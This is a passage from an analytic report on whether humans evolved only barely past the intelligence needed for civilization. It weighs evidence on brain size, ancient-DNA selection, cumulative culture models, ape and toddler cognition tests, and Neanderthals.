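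*Shrunken Social Brains?* cites evidence that diet predicts brain size in primates better than anything else, including the size of social groups. A species can evolve a larger brain only if its food provides enough energy, and cooking may have allowed our ancestors' brains to keep growing by giving them more energy from the same food. If large brains evolved because of social life, we might expect them to have grown again, or at least held steady, when farmers began living in ever larger groups. The apparent decline in brain size is therefore hard to explain on that view.

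Larger brains also make childbirth more dangerous. A human baby's head only just fits through its mother's pelvis, and before modern medicine an obstructed labour often killed both mother and child. Humans partly avoid this problem because their brains grow mostly after birth, from less than a third of adult size. But this makes infants helpless for longer, and their parents and relatives have to feed and guard them for years. A larger adult brain would have required a more dangerous birth, a longer childhood or faster growth after birth.

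These costs can outweigh the benefits. *Homo floresiensis* was a hominin about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until some 50,000 years ago. It could make sophisticated tools, although *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that its brain was about 430 cm³. Some researchers think it descended from *Homo erectus*, in which case its brain shrank by half or more. Others think it descended from an earlier hominin whose brain was already small. Either way, its lineage did not end up with the large brains that evolved elsewhere.

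### What the growth of brains implies

Yudkowsky more optimistically infers from the long rise in brain size that the evolutionary benefit of further growth was increasing. A gene for a larger brain spreads only if the extra ability adds more surviving children than the extra food needs and harder births take away. If each addition to the brain had helped much less than the last, growth would have stopped early. The benefit presumably increased because brains were also becoming better wired, which made added tissue more useful.

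He does not take the growth as a direct measure of how much intelligence a given amount of brain tissue provides. He thinks better mental algorithms (the procedures by which a brain learns and reasons) account for most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, even though human brains are about four times as large. He argues that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, evolution would have produced humans much sooner.

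The weak point in the inference is that the best brain size in the formula rises not only when the benefit *b* goes up but also when the burden *c* goes down. Cooking, better tools and help with childcare could all have lowered *c*. The long rise in brain size shows that the ratio of *b* to *c* kept increasing, but not which of the two changed.

If human brains stopped growing 300,000 years ago, the benefits of further growth no longer outweighed its drawbacks by then. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore compatible with returns to brain growth that were good for most of human evolution and levelled off near the end.

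But energy needs and the difficulty of childbirth mainly limit the brain's size. A better-wired brain of the same size might need no more food and make birth no harder. If Yudkowsky is right that wiring matters more than size, human intelligence could have kept rising long after brains stopped getting bigger.

### The change in brain shape

Fossils show that the human brain reached its modern shape much later than its modern size. The people of Jebel Irhoud, about 300,000 years ago, had long, low braincases. Living people have round ones, as do the Late Pleistocene *Homo sapiens* fossils (no more than about 129,000 years old) that *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* groups with them. Researchers who compare the insides of fossil skulls generally date the arrival of the fully modern shape to between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

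According to *Functional craniology and brain evolution*, most of the rounding comes from a bulge towards the back of the skull, where the parietal bone covers the upper part of the brain. The parietal areas beneath it help people locate objects, guide their hands and direct their attention, all of which matter for making things. If the rounding reflects better wiring in these areas, human ability may have risen until not long before farming began, as the climbing view predicts.

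But skull shape is indirect evidence of intelligence. *Functional craniology and brain evolution* points out that minor physical changes in bone or connective tissue can alter how the parts of the brain fit together. The human face also became smaller and moved back under the braincase, which may have changed the space available to the brain without making anyone more intelligent. Nobody has shown that people with rounder heads think better than others today, and the African finds described earlier don't show a jump in what people made when the modern shape appeared. The change in shape is compatible with the view that intelligence was still rising, but doesn't give it much support.

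### Selection in ancient DNA

Genes offer a more direct test than skulls, because selection changes how common each variant is over time. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 living people. The data were new for 10,016 of the ancient individuals.

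The main difficulty is migration, because when newcomers mixed with or replaced an earlier population, thousands of gene variants became more or less common without any selection. The team measured how closely every person was related to every other, and used this to predict how common each variant should have been in each person's population. They then tested whether knowing when a person lived improved the prediction. If a variant kept becoming more common beyond what relatedness could explain, they counted that as evidence of selection.

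They found 479 places in the genome where selection in one direction was at least 99 per cent probable. The typical advantage was just under 1 per cent per generation. Many of the clearest cases involve immunity. One variant, which gives complete resistance to HIV in people with two copies, spread between about 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, perhaps because it protected against some older disease.

The team then looked for selection on traits that depend on many genes, using polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants. To build such a score for test results, researchers compare the DNA and test results of many living people and estimate how much higher or lower the results are, on average, for each copy of each variant. If one variant goes with results 0.02 standard deviations higher per copy and another with results 0.01 lower, someone with two copies of the first and one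 of the second gets a score of 0.04 minus 0.01, or 0.03.

Over ten thousand years, the average genetic score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations, give or take 0.12. The genetic score for household income rose by 1.12 and the one for years of schooling by 0.63. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago, and then it faded. There was no sign of selection on brain volume.

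Migration probably does not explain the rise. When the team recalculated the schooling score with genetic effects measured in East Asia, where the history of migration was different, they again found selection in West Eurasia. A second check used comparisons within families, which remove most of the influence of differences between social groups. It also suggested selection, but the evidence was weaker because those studies are smaller. The trait that selection favoured in ancient West Eurasia, whatever it was, shares many of its genes with success in modern schools.

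### What the scores can and cannot show

People did not necessarily become more intelligent by the same amount. Even among living people, polygenic scores account for only a modest part of the differences in test results. If that share is 10 per cent, the correlation between the score and the results is about 0.32. A rise of 0.74 in the score would then predict a rise of about 0.23 standard deviations in results, or 3.5 IQ points, for people who grew up in modern conditions. That is about 0.0007 standard deviations per generation, a little below the slowest rate of selection considered earlier. The real genetic change could have been larger, because the scores miss many variants, or smaller or even zero under ancient conditions.

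Nobody went to school 8,000 years ago, so selection can't have acted on schooling, and the variants must have spread because of some other effect. Akbari and colleagues tried to identify that effect by separating the part of the schooling score linked to mental ability from the part linked to other qualities. Both parts rose, and the team could not tell which one selection had acted on. The variants also overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, which became less common as people adapted to farming. Selection may have favoured a healthier metabolism, and the variants for success at school may have spread as a side effect.

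Genetic scores and the traits they predict can move in opposite directions. In Iceland, the variants that predict more schooling became less common during the last century, but Icelanders spent far more years at school than their grandparents had, because changes in society had a larger effect than the change in genes.

These scores give no basis for ranking living populations by intelligence. They can mislead badly even for height, which is much easier to measure. When Akbari and colleagues tracked the height score without correcting for the mixing of populations, they found an apparent trend that had about a 1 in 10¹⁵⁸ probability of arising by chance. It disappeared once they made the correction. Variants also differ in frequency between populations for reasons unrelated to the trait, and an effect measured in one population often fails to predict anything in another, because the measured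 variant is usually only a marker near the one that matters. Differences in schooling, health and wealth add further distortions. Two populations could therefore have very different average scores and the same average ability, or the reverse. The ancient-DNA analysis avoids part of this problem because it tracks change over time after removing differences in ancestry, and it doesn't compare living peoples.

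The dates are the greatest limitation in using this evidence to tell whether intelligence had levelled off. Most of the selection that Akbari and colleagues could measure happened after farming began. The rise they found could be part of a continuing climb, or it could have occurred in a species that had levelled off as foragers and then adapted to a new way of life. They estimate that when the best value for a trait shifts, selection takes about 100 generations, or some 3,000 years, to bring the population close to it. A rise that fades after several thousand years is at least as consistent with such a shift as with a climb that had been under way for two million years.

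The results also make it risky to assume that the recent rise began much earlier. If selection on individual variants had been as widespread and steady for tens of thousands of years as it has been recently, many variants would be universal in some populations and absent from others. Geneticists have found only a few such variants, so selection pressures must have changed over time or become stronger once people began to farm.

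There is less evidence from other regions. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, analysed DNA from 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas and found 31 clear cases of selection, with much in common between regions. That sample is too small to show whether the genetic scores for schooling and test results also rose outside West Eurasia. Nobody can say whether the same variants were already spreading before farming without much more DNA from people who lived then.

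### Which view the evidence favours

The evidence that brain volume had levelled off before farming is fairly strong. Two teams that disagree on most other points both find no growth in *Homo sapiens* during the Pleistocene, and larger brains need more food and make childbirth harder, which explains why growth would stop. Intelligence itself is only somewhat more likely to have levelled off than to have kept rising. The brain's wiring could have improved without any change in volume, and the rounding of the skull may be a sign of this. But widely separated peoples invented farming independently, which suggests that they had inherited much the same ability and that it had changed little since.

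If intelligence had levelled off, the timing argument would be much weaker, but the minimum claim could still be true for a statistical reason. Suppose a shelf is so high that only men at least three standard deviations taller than average can reach it, about one in 740. Those men will be only about 2 cm taller than they need to be, on average, because the number of men falls rapidly with each extra centimetre at that height. Similarly, if most lineages of clever animals level off far below the threshold for civilization, the rare one that levels off above it will probably exceed it only slightly.

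The size of the surplus in human terms depends on how much species differ from one another. In the shelf example, the average surplus is 0.28 standard deviations of the levels at which species settle. If those levels vary four times as widely as ability varies among people, that is 1.1 human standard deviations, slightly above the limit in the minimum claim. If they vary only twice as widely, it is about 0.6, and the claim would probably be true. Nobody has a good estimate of that variation. The best place to look for one is among the other hominins, some of which had brains as large as ours.

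## Individual intelligence or shared culture

This report has so far treated the threshold for civilization as a level of individual intelligence, but no individual could build a civilization alone. People farm, smelt metal and write using techniques that earlier generations worked out. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that humans had to learn from one another to spread across a wider range than any other land species. If this is right, the threshold our ancestors barely passed may have been one for cumulative culture, and we could infer little from the minimum claim about how well they could reason.

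*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites a standard illustration, Robert Burke's 1860 expedition across Australia. The explorers had advanced equipment and spent months in the desert, but they did not learn how to live there. Burke died of malnutrition in country where Aboriginal people had fed themselves for thousands of years. He was presumably no less intelligent than they were, but he lacked the knowledge they had learned from their parents.

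Civilization needs several abilities, including reasoning about physical causes and learning from other people, and a species can start one only when it has enough of each. Even if the timing argument works, it shows only that a species is near the minimum for whichever ability it developed last. Our ancestors might have reasoned well enough a million years ago but learned well enough from each other only 60,000 years ago. They would then have been at the minimum for social learning, but possibly far above it in reasoning.

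### The start-up problem

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known defender of the cultural view. According to *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016), his book *The Secret of Our Success* argues that humans dominate other species because of the tools and institutions that cumulative culture produces, not because individuals are especially smart. Clarke and Heyes are sympathetic to this general view. But if culture is so useful, Henrich has to explain why other clever animals never came to depend on it.

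He calls the obstacle the start-up problem. An animal that learns only by itself gains less and less from a larger brain, because it can discover only so much in one lifetime. A much larger brain is worth having only if the animal can learn from a stock of knowledge that others hold, such as how to cook, hunt and make tools. But a species needs large brains to build up that stock in the first place.

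The earlier formula for the best brain size, *b*/*c*, shows how a species can get stuck with small brains. Suppose the best size without culture is 400 cm³, and useful knowledge accumulates only in a species whose brains average at least 600 cm³. That knowledge triples *b*, so the best size becomes 1,200 cm³. An individual born with a 600 cm³ brain into the small-brained species has nobody to learn from and has to maintain tissue it can't use, so selection pushes the species back to 400 cm³. If something carries the whole species past 600 cm³, selection favours still larger brains, up to 1,200 cm³.

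Henrich suggests that living on the ground got our ancestors past this point. It freed their hands and made it easier to find tools that others had left behind. Predators forced them into larger groups, where they could watch more individuals at work. In these groups, some males did better by staying with one female than by fighting every rival, and lasting pairs gave children more known relatives who could feed them and whom they could learn from. This made slow-growing, large-brained children easier to raise. Henrich admits that this history is speculative, but a mathematical model by Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues supports the more general idea that only a narrow range of conditions lets brain size and culture increase each other.

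This loop is a problem for the claim that humans are at the minimum. In the example, brain size levels off at twice what accumulation required, so the species is well above the minimum for culture. It would be at the minimum for civilization only if civilization required much more intelligence than the first stage of culture, or if farming began while the loop was still running.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

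Adult humans can do many things that apes can't, but they have had years of instruction. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to reduce this difference in instruction by testing children too young for school. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10. The apes lived in African and Indonesian sanctuaries. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

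The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. For example, participants had to follow a reward as the experimenter moved it, choose the larger of two amounts, or rake in food with a stick. The social tasks included solving a problem after watching someone else solve it, following a pointing gesture to find a reward, and working out what a person had tried and failed to do.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
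|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding other minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

In a test by Herrmann and her colleagues, children matched chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar amount on both. The researchers conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that adults owe most of their other mental advantages to what those skills let them learn as children.

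The average for the physical tasks hides differences between them. Chimpanzees were far better at using the stick, with 74 per cent succeeding against 23 per cent of the children. Children were better at all three causal tasks in which they had to judge before acting, such as telling from a rattle which cup held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human skill might therefore be a general ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. In that case, the results would fit a difference in reasoning as well as one in social learning.

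Guessing also makes differences in knowledge look smaller. Participants could succeed by chance on about 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. If one group knows the answer on 20 per cent of trials and another on 40 per cent, and both guess correctly half the time on the rest, they will score 60 and 70 per cent, even though the second group knows the answer twice as often.

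Later work gives a stronger reason for doubt. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and found, to their surprise, that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends the comparison to birds. Either these animals are all about equally good at physical reasoning, or the tests are too easy to separate them. If the tests are too easy, equal scores are weak evidence that a child reasons no better than a chimpanzee.

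The toddlers' brains were also still growing, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. If two children of different ages get the same score, we would still expect the younger one to do better eventually. Culture had already influenced the toddlers, since they had been using language for about a year. They all came from one German city, and *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* points out that researchers rarely test children outside Westernized, industrialized societies. The paper also cites studies in which children outperform chimpanzees on physical tasks.

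The experiment shows that the large human advantage in social learning appears before school could have produced it. It can't show how well adult humans would reason without culture, and no ethical experiment could, since that would require raising children in isolation.

### When knowledge began to accumulate

If cumulative culture was the last thing civilization needed, when it began matters more than when any change in the brain occurred. Paige and Perreault (2024) estimated when it began by counting the steps ancient toolmakers followed to make stone tools. To find out how complex a tool can be without accumulated knowledge, they looked at tools made by other primates, attempts by people who had never worked stone, and stones flaked at random.

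According to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), tools took 1 to 6 steps to make from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, within the range that needs no accumulated knowledge. Between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago they took 4 to 7, slightly exceeding that range. The number then rose quickly to between 5 and 18. Paige and Perreault infer that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a compatible range, 750,000 to 125,000 years ago, based on tools that people today find hard or impossible to learn to make by observation alone.

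Simple tools could also have had a long cultural history. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost the skill. People may also have accumulated knowledge about plants or wooden tools earlier without leaving evidence that survives as stone does, so 600,000 years ago is better read as the latest date when accumulation could have begun.

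Even counting from the latest date, some 588,000 years passed before the first farms, about twice the age of our species. Brains grew during that time. On Tattersall's averages, *Homo heidelbergensis*, which lived near the start of this period, had a brain about 2.2 standard deviations smaller than that of Pleistocene *Homo sapiens* and 0.8 smaller than that of people today. Brain volume is a poor measure of learning ability, but these figures give no reason to think that modern humans are barely capable of cumulative culture.

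The cultural objection therefore needs a later and more demanding threshold. Morgan and Feldman (2024) offer one in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*: a culture must keep developing, as human culture has so far. They argue that other animals' traditions accumulate too. A young leafcutter queen carries a mouthful of her mother's fungus to her new colony, and over millions of years the ants' fungus has become genetically different from its wild relatives. Humpback whales' songs change, spread between groups and grow more complex. But these animal traditions eventually stop developing.

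Thomas Morgan suggests, as reported in Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), that other animals may be unable to imagine long sequences of actions or goals within goals. To make his sons' breakfast, he has to fetch the pots, combine the ingredients, cook them and serve the food, and each stage has its own steps. Stone tools provide some evidence of such planning. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counts four nested levels in the earliest method of striking flakes and six in a later one, which required toolmakers to prepare the surface before striking it.

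In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) distinguishes between improving a technique that relies on a known effect and finding new effects to exploit. Archers can improve bows for centuries without learning anything about metal. He argues that human culture is open-ended because people keep finding new effects to exploit, such as the way heat turns ore into copper.

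On both accounts, the barrier to open-ended culture lies partly in individual minds, because someone has to hold the nested plan in memory or notice the new effect before anyone else can copy it. This weakens the objection, which relies on a sharper contrast between intelligence and culture. The threshold is also hard to date, because archaeologists can't tell whether a stretch of steadily improving tools came from a tradition that had crossed it or from one that would stall 50,000 years later.

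### How numbers might limit technology

The same people can have very different technology depending on how many of them there are. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago, and its people later seem to have had a simpler set of tools than their mainland relatives. In 2004, Henrich proposed a mathematical model to explain this by population size.

In the model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last. Most copies are worse than the original, and the most common result falls short by an amount *α*, which is larger for harder skills. But copies vary, by an amount *β*, and a few turn out better than the original. In a population of *N* people, the average skill changes in each generation by

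−*α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.577).

The first term is the loss from poor copying. The second is the gain from the population's luckiest or most gifted learners, and it rises with *N* because a larger population has more of them.

If *α* is seven times *β*, gains and losses of skill balance at about 616 people. A population of 500 loses 0.2*β* of skill each generation, while one of 5,000 gains 2.1*β*, even though its members are no better at learning. Ability also matters. If a species copied less well, so that *α* was eight times *β*, it would need about 1,674 people to break even, 2.7 times as many.

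In the model, people can lose skills, so a species below the break-even point never builds a civilization, however long it waits. The earlier calculation with outliers assumed that nobody forgets an invention, so a less able species would only take longer. Skill loss therefore makes the threshold for civilization sharper, which helps the minimum claim. But the threshold depends on population size as well as ability, so a species could cross it by becoming more numerous without becoming more intelligent.

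In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas adapted Henrich's model to many groups exchanging members and ideas. They used it to argue that beads, engravings and complex tools appeared at different times in different regions because populations became dense enough at different times. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) tested both models with more cautious assumptions about how skills vary and how carefully people choose whom to copy, and found that Henrich's results largely held but the 2009 model's did not.

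Archaeological evidence has given both models less support. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the Tasmanian record doesn't fit their predictions. According to Leiden University's *population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), the researchers also found no data showing that modern behaviour emerged while populations were growing. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* notes that Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but went on making canoes, clothes and stone tools, which are more complex. In Henrich's model, a shrinking population should lose the hardest skills first.

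Studies of recent societies offer mixed evidence that larger populations have more complex tools. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does, and that more than two-thirds of all tests do not support an effect of population size.

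Laboratory experiments also disagree. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that techniques are more likely to improve over successive groups of participants when the groups are larger or partly connected, and when people can teach or talk. But larger groups did worse when *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* tested this with paper planes. The planes flew further over time when each newcomer learned from one earlier participant, though they improved about as much when people practised alone. They didn't improve when newcomers could learn from two or four people, possibly because the extra designs overloaded the newcomers' working memory. If so, larger groups help only people who can cope with the extra information, and a species can't always make up for lower individual intelligence with a larger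 population.

Contact between groups may matter more than population size. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* reports simulations in which sparse populations of African foragers kept their complex techniques as long as distant camps adopted ideas from one another at least as fast as people lost them. The Polar Inuit of north-western Greenland stopped making kayaks and bows after an epidemic in the nineteenth century, apparently because the people who knew how had died. They started making them again some decades later, when migrants from Baffin Island showed them how. Their technology declined and recovered too fast for a change in inherited ability to be the cause.

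Population size has not been shown to explain the long wait before farming, but it is well established that people with the same level of ability can produce very different technology. For example, an observer who judged the Polar Inuit's ability by their tools in 1850 would have underestimated it.

### Is communication a one-time gain?

Yudkowsky considers the cultural objection in an imagined dialogue with himself in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Humans landed on the moon and chimpanzees didn't, but humans are also far more numerous and can talk and write. If population and language explain more of the difference, better brains explain less of it.

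His first reply is that the causes work together. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably never understand linear algebra. The sceptic answers that speech and writing still changed what thinking can achieve, because they let its results accumulate across populations and centuries. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, a species can gain from crossing it only once, and humans already have.

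Yudkowsky suggests that humans may have come only 1 per cent of the way towards fully sharing what they know. They can't copy a complete skill from one mind to another, or make thousands of telepathic Einsteins. The sceptic replies that the first 1 per cent may have brought most of the benefit. A thousand people who pass on a little of what they know might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, but a thousand perfect communicators might not outdo a hundred million ordinary ones. Yudkowsky asks why, if most of the gain had already come, the printing press seems to have brought gains well above those of speech and writing.

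Two simple models help to decide between them. In the first, each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The total settles at 1.01 units if that share is 1 per cent, 2 if it is 50 per cent, 10 if it is 90 per cent, and 100 if it is 99 per cent. Passing on a small share therefore adds almost nothing, and most of the gain comes as the share approaches 100 per cent.

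In the second model, people make new discoveries by building on old ones, so the amount they add is proportional to what they already know. Knowledge keeps growing if additions even slightly exceed losses, and dwindles if they fall short. Crossing this threshold is decisive, as the sceptic says, but faster growth beyond it also makes a large difference. Over the 480 generations since the first farms, knowledge that grew by 1 per cent per generation would have increased about 119-fold, and at 2 per cent about 13,400-fold. There may be a one-time threshold, but the sceptic has no good reason to think that most of the benefit came from crossing it.

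Another version of the objection, found in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, is that any mind that reaches the human level can understand anything understandable, so there are no superintelligences. Yudkowsky finds this weaker than the argument from communication. Some people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With unlimited time and paper, they could simulate a great mathematician's brain by hand, but they still wouldn't understand the subject themselves.

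Yudkowsky ends by accepting that hominins have crossed real thresholds, but he doubts that "such a young species as ours" is already 99 per cent past one, rather than 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent. This applies the timing argument to communication, and it has the same weakness. Our species is young, but by Paige and Perreault's date, cumulative culture is about twice as old. People have also extended their communication through writing and print, without evolving. His reply is good evidence that we haven't reached the far end of the scale. Whether we are 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent past the threshold matters little for his purposes, but the minimum claim depends on which is true.

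### How culture raises ability

Culture also changes the minds of the people who inherit it, so we can't judge the founders of civilization by their descendants. In slides for a talk, Henrich (2016) lists mental tools that people get from others, including number systems, ways of describing space and the ideas of the wheel, the spring and compressed air. An engineer who knows about springs has a head start over someone who has never seen one, even if both were born with the same ability.

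Yudkowsky mentions thirty-seven as a concept that humans can grasp and chimpanzees can't. But the Oksapmin of Papua New Guinea traditionally counted using 27 body parts, and children who grow up with a system like that and go to school learn larger numbers as other children do. The toddlers that Herrmann and her colleagues tested were no better with quantities than chimpanzees. Much of the difference between an adult's arithmetic and an ape's must therefore develop after toddlerhood, and a good deal of it comes from teaching.

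Writing is too recent for anyone to have evolved an instinct for it. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that people gradually shaped written characters to resemble the combinations of edges we see in natural scenes, which our visual system could already process. More controversially, he claims that speech and music fit older abilities in the same way. In his view, culture makes humans look more different from other apes than our brains alone would.

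Schooling and nutrition affect test results too. In many countries, scores rose by roughly three IQ points per decade during the twentieth century. At that rate, they rise one standard deviation in 50 years, which is the whole margin that the minimum claim allows. Some of the gain probably reflects familiarity with tests and abstract puzzles. But better food and health also affect the brain, and too little iodine during pregnancy may damage the child's brain permanently.

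People today may therefore be well above the threshold in developed ability, even if their inherited ability is no higher than that of the first farmers. This doesn't refute the minimum claim, which is about inherited ability, but it does mean that the right example of "least intelligent" is an illiterate farmer of 12,000 years ago rather than a modern physicist who has benefited from everything that came after.

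Culture may also have raised inherited ability. Henrich argues that cultural evolution drove genetic evolution and still does, because good learners gain more when there is more to learn. The rise in genetic scores after farming began fits this, but could have other causes. If Henrich is right, civilization produced some of the gap between our intelligence and the minimum needed to build it, and its founders were closer to that minimum than we are.

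### Which ability came last?

The cultural objection is strongest if social learning and reasoning are separate abilities, so that a species could have barely enough of one and plenty of the other. Experiments with orangutans suggest that the two are connected. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species, using animals kept in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatrans solved problems better and explored them more cautiously. This fits the idea that selection for learning from others also improves an animal's ability to solve problems alone, although two species can differ for many other reasons.

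If social learning and reasoning rose together in our ancestors, a small surplus in social learning makes a huge surplus in reasoning less likely, but nobody knows how closely the two were connected. The toddler experiment doesn't measure how much reasoning ability humans have to spare, and cumulative culture is old enough to suggest that our surplus in the simpler kinds of social learning isn't small. Humans could still plausibly be near the minimum for the more demanding kind, in which people keep, combine and extend what others know without reaching a limit. How close they are to the minimum in memory, planning and individual reasoning is an open question. A species that reasoned better than we do but learned less well from one another might never have developed farming, and that failure would not show that it was less intelligent.

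## Whether Neanderthals and other extinct humans could have done it

The most direct test of the minimum claim would be to see whether a species slightly less intelligent than ours would have built towns if it had lived through the past 12,000 years. Extinct hominins are the closest we have to that test. In the 2011 exchange about the claim, one defender listed seven of them, from *Homo habilis* to the Neanderthals, and counted their failure to build a civilization as relevant data. The critic replied that Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, made spears and axes, had tools for sewing clothes and seem to have cared for their wounded. He conceded that they might have got some of these tools by trading with *Homo sapiens* or copying them.

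### What their failure can show

The minimum claim is false if any hominin noticeably less intelligent than us could have started a civilization. If none of them could have, the threshold lies between the most capable of them and us. A hominin as intelligent as us would not directly test the claim, whatever it did.

A species that never built a civilization may still have been capable of it, since *Homo sapiens* also built none for most of its existence. As far as anyone knows, all other hominins died out before the Holocene, so none lived in the only climate in which anyone has farmed. A bad climate would explain all seven failures, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence.

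The warm intervals between earlier ice ages might have given some extinct humans a chance to start farming. These intervals have come roughly every 100,000 years for the past 800,000 years, so Neanderthals lived through about four and *Homo erectus* through at least eight. The table gives the probability that a species capable of farming would never have started, depending on how likely it was to start in any one interval.

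| Chance of starting in one warm interval | Neanderthals: none in four | *Homo erectus*: none in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% |

In the middle row, the lack of farms favours incapacity by a factor of about 3 for Neanderthals and 10 for *Homo erectus*. The top row is more realistic for Neanderthals. People later invented farming in about ten places, but only the Near East was in the Neanderthals' range, so by Holocene standards we would expect one invention. We halve that because the earlier warm intervals were shorter, and divide it by ten because far fewer people lived there, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance that Neanderthals capable of farming would have invented it. The absence of Neanderthal farms is therefore almost no evidence that they were incapable. *Homo erectus* had more chances and occupied much more of Africa and Asia, so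 its failure to farm is better evidence of incapacity.

### What Neanderthals made

The lack of farms can't settle whether Neanderthals could have built a civilization, so researchers look for signs of their ability in what they left behind. *A decorated raven bone from the Zaskalnaya VI (Kolosovskaya) Neanderthal site, Crimea* (2017) lists control of fire, organized living spaces, varied ways of hunting dangerous animals, and hafting (fixing stone points to handles). Neanderthals made some of the glue for hafting by heating birch bark to produce tar, although experimenters disagree about how much planning this took.

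Neanderthals also used pigment. According to *Birds of a Feather* (2012), early Neanderthals were using it at Maastricht-Belvédère in the Netherlands between 200,000 and 250,000 years ago, at least as early as the first suggested use by modern humans in South Africa. The paper also argues that Neanderthals wore feathers as ornaments. *On the antiquity of language* cites pierced shells from Spain, coloured with ochre, that are about 50,000 years old and predate the arrival of modern humans in the region. These shells partly answer sceptics who have pointed to Neanderthals' lack of beads, figurines and cave art.

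The evidence that Neanderthals painted caves is less secure. In 2018 a team led by Dirk Hoffmann dated mineral crusts that had formed over painted markings in three Spanish caves. The oldest crusts dated to more than 64,000 years ago, about 20,000 years before *Homo sapiens* is thought to have reached Spain, which would mean Neanderthals made the markings. The method measures how much of a crust's uranium has decayed into thorium, and critics replied that water can wash uranium out of a crust and make it look too old. Randall White and a large group of colleagues concluded in 2020 that there was still no archaeological evidence that Neanderthals had made the paintings.

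In *Neandertal Demise*, Villa and Roebroeks (2014) compared the Neanderthal record with that of modern humans living in Africa at the same time. They found no data showing that Neanderthals were inferior in technology, social life or thought. They also warn that archaeologists who assume inferiority tend to read too much into small biological differences. The comparison is fair because it uses modern humans of the same period, not later farmers. But it covers tools, ornaments and hunting, and two species could be equally good at these even if only one could have founded a town.

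Interbreeding is another argument that Neanderthals had minds similar to ours. Most people outside Africa carry some Neanderthal DNA, so children of mixed parentage must have grown up and had children of their own. The paper on the raven bone argues that this would have been unlikely if the two groups had differed greatly in cognition, for example if one of them had no language. That is reasonable for large differences, but interbreeding doesn't rule out the difference of about one standard deviation that the minimum claim depends on, since nearly half of all randomly chosen pairs of living people differ by at least that much.

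### Small and isolated populations

There were also few Neanderthals. DNA from a Neanderthal woman from the Altai mountains of Siberia shows that her parents were as closely related as half-siblings. Neanderthals' low genetic diversity suggests that their breeding population was only a few thousand for long periods.

Small numbers could have held Neanderthals back in two ways. The first is genetic. Selection can't reliably remove a harmful mutation that reduces fitness by less than about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of breeders. That limit is 0.017 per cent with 3,000 breeders and 0.005 per cent with 10,000. Mutations with effects between those limits would have accumulated in the smaller population but not in the larger one, so Neanderthals may have been less healthy, or less able, than we would expect from their brains.

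The second is that fewer people make fewer discoveries, and in models such as Henrich's they also lose more skills. If discoveries depend on rare outliers, a population 43 times smaller is at the same disadvantage as one whose average ability is a standard deviation lower. If five million people were alive when farming began, a population 43 times smaller would be about 116,000, and most estimates of Neanderthal numbers are lower. Their small numbers alone could therefore explain their failure. The minimum claim is about a species as numerous as the first farmers, and Neanderthals were never that numerous.

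### The case for a real difference

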